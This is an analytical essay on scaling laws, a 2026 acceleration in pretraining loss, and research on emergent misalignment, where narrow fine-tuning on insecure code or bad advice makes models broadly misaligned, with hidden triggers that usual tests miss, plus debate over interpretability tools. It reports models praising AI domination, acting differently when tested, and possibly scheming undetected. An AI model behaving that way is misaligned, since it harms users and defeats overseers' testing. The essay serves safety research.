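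"Contingent" is easier to defend, because the quanta theory depends on some skills being far more useful than others, in a pattern close to a power law. Word frequencies do follow such a pattern, known as Zipf's law, but that is a fact about human language, which might have been different. The theories also depend on training being successful. Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn the most useful skills first, but they don't show why small adjustments to billions of weights should reliably achieve this. The scaling theories leave that part of deep learning's success largely unexplained.

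Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out what it takes to understand why something is so. A person must have a correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it, including about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Beisbart is concerned with what people can learn about the world from networks, but the same conditions apply to understanding networks themselves. The scaling theories offer explanations that people can reason with, but people lack good reason to accept one over the others, which limits what they can conclude when circumstances change.

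### When the curve bends

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this number is the best way to follow progress in AI, because most other techniques only harness abilities that come from learning to predict. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

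In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not by itself break any scaling law, because the laws relate loss to size, data and computation, whereas OpenAI's graph shows only dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis. Under the laws, if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the excess loss shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that computation, data or methods improved much faster than before, or that the measurements are flawed.

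People have offered several reasons:

- Better data and methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some innovations pay off only in large training runs, which small experiments would miss.
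- A backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before.
- Measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but doubts it himself.

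The backlog seems the simplest explanation, since it accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall. It is compatible with better data and methods, since the backlog would have consisted of those improvements. Either way, decisions and difficulties at a company caused the bend, and nobody could have discovered that by studying the parts of the models.

A law without an agreed mechanism is reliable only while the recipe stays the same. Developers can use it to plan the next model in a series, and a departure from the curve shows that something is new, but they cannot use the law to predict when the curve will bend or how far. Knowing the mechanism could partly solve this problem. Liu and colleagues expect the law to change above about 70 billion parameters, because developers then mostly add layers instead of widening them. If they are right, developers could predict that change from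 a model's design before training it, whereas under the quanta theory they would have to look at the training text. No such theory could have given the date of February 2026, but an accepted one could have indicated which changes in recipe would matter.

Inferring abilities from loss is less certain still. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from later stages of training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Lorica attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool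 for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training, but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

The 2026 bend also does not appear in two broader indexes of capability. METR hypothesised in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

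Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one might make such predictions by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. That would be feasible for a skill such as closing brackets, which leaves an obvious trace in text. It is much harder to see how to count the times a talent for research mathematics, or for deceiving people, would help to predict the next word.

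## Emergent misalignment and the explanation a safety decision needs

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a regularity that nobody had predicted. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant replied with code containing a security hole, without mentioning it. According to a Japanese press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including one that AI should enslave humanity. On a chosen set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original model gave no misaligned answers.

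A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers intend, for instance by trying to harm its users. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow habit made the model misaligned in general. (The name has little to do with weak emergence.)

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone can't be the reason, because the assistant also writes it in the teaching control. The difference is that the user wants the insecure code in the teaching control, while in the main experiment it harms an unsuspecting user. The controls therefore gave evidence for an explanation in terms of training data before anyone had looked inside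 the model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching control's examples and found that it did give misaligned answers if the test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

The weights and the questions determine the answers, so the existence claim holds here. But a company that discovers such a model must decide whether to release, repair or retrain it, and knowing that a reason exists doesn't help with that decision. When *Nature* published the study in January 2026, Nature Asia said it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others. Researchers have proposed explanations at three levels, and each suggests different remedies.

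### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that there is nothing special about code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, and used it as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit bad behaviour, and record the average activity of every feature.
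2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity increased most.
3. Steer the models with each of these, by replacing the activations h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is a strength. Keep the features that make the original model misaligned when α is positive and the fine-tuned models better behaved when α is negative.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly, to find out what they represent.

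The procedure left ten features. The most powerful one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by asking it to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. On this account, making a malicious character more active during fine-tuning raises the probability of insecure code and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits then also show up in answers about money or boredom.

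Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by eroding the model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. This can't be the full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

The persona account led to two practical tools, one of which is steering. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model the team had, without making the answers incoherent. But suppressing such features in the original model did little harm. They seem to protect against misalignment that the toxic persona drives.

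The other tool is an alarm based on how active the toxic persona is. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the persona was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues present this as an early warning, but the test may have missed misalignment that was already there. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on only 5% insecure code give misaligned answers when asked to reply with a Python string.

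In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only 25 of the 126 features the team picked by their descriptions produced misalignment. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also didn't predict how well suppressing it would cure a misaligned model, though one would expect it to if the feature were simply the cause.

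All of this is good evidence for the component claim. The account is short, with ten features out of 2.1 million, because it explains only the difference between two models and leaves the original model unexplained. It also doesn't explain how the toxic persona leads to a particular sentence, which Wang and colleagues say may require analysing circuits.

### A shared direction

Two companion papers from 2025, one led by Edward Turner and the other by Anna Soligo, made the effect as simple as they could. As Wang and colleagues report, Turner's group produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a change to a single weight matrix W:

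W′ = W + baᵀ.

For any input x, this adds (a·x)b to the output, so it always moves the activations along b, by an amount that depends on x. If W has 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, it contains 70 million numbers, while a and b together contain 19,000.

Soligo's group then looked for a direction in the activations by averaging them over a model's misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector v to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned. Removing v from the activations of many misaligned models made them behave better. To remove it, the group scaled v to length 1 and replaced each activation vector h with h − (h·v)v. Directions from models with different training data were similar, mostly with a cosine above 0.8. If this held generally, a company could find the direction once and use it to repair any model built on the same original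 model.

In 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it does not hold generally. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, so they were practically at right angles. The team then tried to repair the medical model:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
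|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The medical model's own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

Removing v tripled the rate, so v cannot represent only misalignment. The insecure-code direction presumably also includes something that the medical model's good behaviour depends on, but nobody has identified it. Removing the direction is therefore reliable as a remedy only in the model it came from, or in closely related models.

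Finding a direction also doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model in three ways, on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each version they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment, and three heads were in the top five every time. Restoring the original output of the top five lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Changing random heads in the same layers had little effect. But these rates come from only nine questions, and more than half of the misalignment in the medical model remained, so the five heads are at most part of the mechanism. All three training sets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues' results give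 reason to doubt that a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

### What the data teach, and what is easiest to learn

Personas and directions describe what changed in the model, but they don't explain why training made it bad in general, when being bad only about medicine would have fitted the medical examples equally well.

Soligo and colleagues addressed this in a later paper, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises as showing that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution has the lower loss even on the narrow task. This account resembles the explanation of grokking, in which training favours the more efficient of two methods.

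Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They found no run that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tried only a few schedules on one model, so this is weak evidence that no such solution exists, but it suggests that ordinary adjustments to training won't produce one.

This account led to a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and leave it out when people use the model. If the model becomes malicious because malice makes the training answers more probable, then an instruction that already makes them probable should leave less pressure on the model's default behaviour to change. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment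 in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-2.5-32B, while the models still learned the narrow task.

It didn't remove the behaviour altogether. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies, and each left misalignment that particular contexts could bring out:

- Diluting the bad data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4o was almost perfectly behaved on the usual questions. With an instruction to answer as a Python string, it was misaligned 22.3% of the time.
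- Training on good data afterwards. Models still reacted to code-like prompts after 10,000 helpful examples.
- Inoculation. The inoculating instruction brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning.

In a variant with recipes, 20% of the training examples were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

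These findings also raise a doubt about Wang and colleagues' most encouraging result, that about 120 examples of secure code cured a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely, because they tested the cured model on the usual kinds of question, without such triggers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a separate doubt about quick cures. In their experiment, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a model at once. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

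Li and colleagues try to predict which questions will bring out the misalignment. They run the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the training examples and on a test question, and compute

distance = 1 − cos(h, c),

where h is the activation for the test question and c is the average activation over the training examples. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A developer could compute this distance before deciding whether to train, which makes it the most useful of these accounts for planning. However, it did not predict how the answers change when someone rewords a question or adds a random token to it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found a similar pattern for inoculated models.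 Prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they are closer, in the activations, to the inoculating context, and this works better than comparing the texts themselves.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona, because models only instructed to be evil showed no such dependence on distance. The lack of dependence is partly an effect of averaging, since the average correlation for instructed models was −0.08 but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In any case, the two accounts are compatible, since training may change the persona features while the data determine which questions activate them. Dubiński and colleagues speak of "conditional personas" for this reason.

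It is still unclear what makes training data dangerous. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the persona features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these pages did not make models misaligned without also making them incoherent. But when a language model turned the same pages into questions and answers, training on these made up to 10% of answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style was responsible. Zhang and colleagues' results point to the format, because they got broad misalignment from chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum. Even the most popular answers caused some misalignment, though the least popular caused more. Li and colleagues also found that format matters, since the same content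 caused much more misalignment when written as advice than as code.

| Explanation | Remedy | Result | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Restore the assistant feature | Below 1% misaligned on test questions | How the features produce an answer |
| Shared direction | Remove the direction | Works within one family of training data, backfires outside it | What else the direction carries |
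| Data and ease of learning | Inoculate during training | Good behaviour on usual questions, but triggers remain | What makes data dangerous |

### The argument over whether safety needs mechanisms

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can't stop AI progress but can influence the order in which things happen, and that they should learn to understand models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Much of his case rests on the risk that models will deceive people. If a model has learned to hide its aims, behavioural tests may not detect them, so people have to examine its internal workings.

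Conditional misalignment partly supports him, since the usual questions didn't reveal it even though the models showed no sign of trying to hide anything. But Dubiński and colleagues found it with behavioural tests. They knew what was in the training data, so they knew which cues to try.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the opposing case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are complex systems like the weather, with countless weak connections between their parts. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte. If such a short description were adequate, they argue, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. A summary also omits rare cases, which are often the dangerous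 ones.

The argument from size is convincing against a complete explanation of a whole model, but less so against an explanation of one regularity, because ten features explain a good deal about why a fine-tuned model behaves worse than the original. The point about rare cases is stronger. The summary "This model answers harmlessly" is accurate for the fish-recipe model on nearly every topic, but wrong on the topic that matters.

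Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the record of interpretability research. In one study, a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produced nearly the same picture after researchers had set some of the network's layers to random values. DeepMind took months to analyse how its Chinchilla model did one specific task, and the analysis held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University replies that the research has led to improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped people design better alternatives to the transformer. This is evidence that understanding mechanisms can help people build better models, but not that it can help make them safe.

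Instead of circuits, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. The shared direction that Soligo and colleagues found is this kind of result. Wang and colleagues found directions using SAEs, which Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, and then used those directions in the way Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. So the two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans, and they mainly disagree about whether it is worth going on from directions to circuits.

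### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The most damaging evidence against SAEs came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on them. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving them lower priority. It had compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from the activations h, and researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples.

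The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been fitted to. A probe limited to one SAE feature did not fit even its own training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

One reason is that an SAE reconstructs h imperfectly. If some of the evidence of harmful intent is in the part it misses, a probe on the SAE's features can't use that evidence, though a probe on h can. The team found that probes on the reconstruction also did worse on new kinds of prompt, which suggests that this was part of the problem.

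This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' report that SAEs got them further, faster than simpler methods. The DeepMind team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. Wang and colleagues knew that the model had become malicious but not which concepts were involved, so they used the SAE to produce a list of candidates to test. When they ranked features using only the training data, without any misaligned answers, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. However, someone would have had to recognise those features as important, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a known fault and brief fine-tuning. Feature lists also depend on the size of the dictionary, so failing to find a "deception" feature would not show that a model is honest.

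A probe is therefore enough for deciding whether to block a prompt, even though it explains hardly anything. A company could use one without accepting any of the claims about components, simplicity or intelligibility.

### Pragmatists and reverse engineers

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network, now leads DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead, because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from full reverse engineering. It advises researchers to pick a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated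 only if those fail. It still welcomes work driven by curiosity, provided the work has a time limit and is checked against such a task at the end.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet can recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In Anthropic's work on this problem, simple steering worked better than complex methods.

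Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death are "greatly exaggerated". He cites steady progress towards simpler, more faithful circuits. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, especially when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. For example, an honest model and a scheming one might give identical answers in every test anyone can run.

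A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to asking for a path to impact in advance, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all within ten years. This is true of great discoveries, but many research programmes with no foreseeable use never turned out to have one. The argument therefore supports funding some ambitious work, but not expecting it to succeed.

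One complaint in the 2026 discussion around *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model but compete on scores with people who don't. On this view, the methods that stay in use are the ones that improve scores, whether or not they produce understanding. But a method that never improves any outcome may not have produced understanding either. The complaint is also much weaker if the tasks are chosen sensibly, because some tasks, such as finding an unknown fault, can't be done well just by trying to improve a score.

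Neither side had settled the matter by late 2026. Haseeb and Tahir's October work moved from directions to attention heads, as Gao would want, and recovered part of a mechanism. The advances more useful to someone training a model, such as predicting which questions will get bad answers, used simple measurements of distance. ARC's estimation programme is a third option because it uses a network's internal structure without requiring people to understand it.

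### Whether an explanation exists and whether it is worth finding

The two sides often argue past each other because they confuse whether a network has a simple explanation with whether looking for one is worth the expense. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about terabytes concerns whether a short, intelligible explanation exists. DeepMind's results with probes concern whether a particular tool is worth using. SAEs could score poorly because they fail to find a simple mechanism that does exist. Gao's circuits show that some networks have simple mechanisms, but not that a company should pay for weeks of analysis before each release.

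The value of an explanation depends on the decision and on what other information is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fine-tuned model in five is misaligned in response to some trigger. Releasing a misaligned model does 100 units of damage, and replacing any model with a clean one costs 10. Without further information, the expected damage from releasing a model is 20, so the company should replace it. If the usual test questions never reveal the fault, a model that passes them is just as likely to be misaligned as before, and the company should still replace it.

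Now suppose that the company knows what was in the training data and can test the likely triggers, which catches nine faulty models in ten and never rejects a good one. A model that passes has a probability of

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

of being faulty, so the company should release it. A perfect explanation of the model would then save only about 2.2 more units on average. If nobody knows the triggers, though, the cheap test isn't available, and a perfect explanation is worth 8 units. It would show which one model in five to replace, and so lower the expected cost from 10 to 2.

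On this view, the pragmatists are right about faults that people can describe and test for, and the case for ambitious work depends on the other faults. A useful experiment would be to train models with hidden triggers, give them to researchers who don't know the triggers, and compare how many faults each method finds for the same amount of work. The rise in the toxic persona at 5% bad data is a hint that internal features can reveal such a fault on ordinary questions. The evidence would be much stronger if the same were true of faults that nobody had already learned to recognise.
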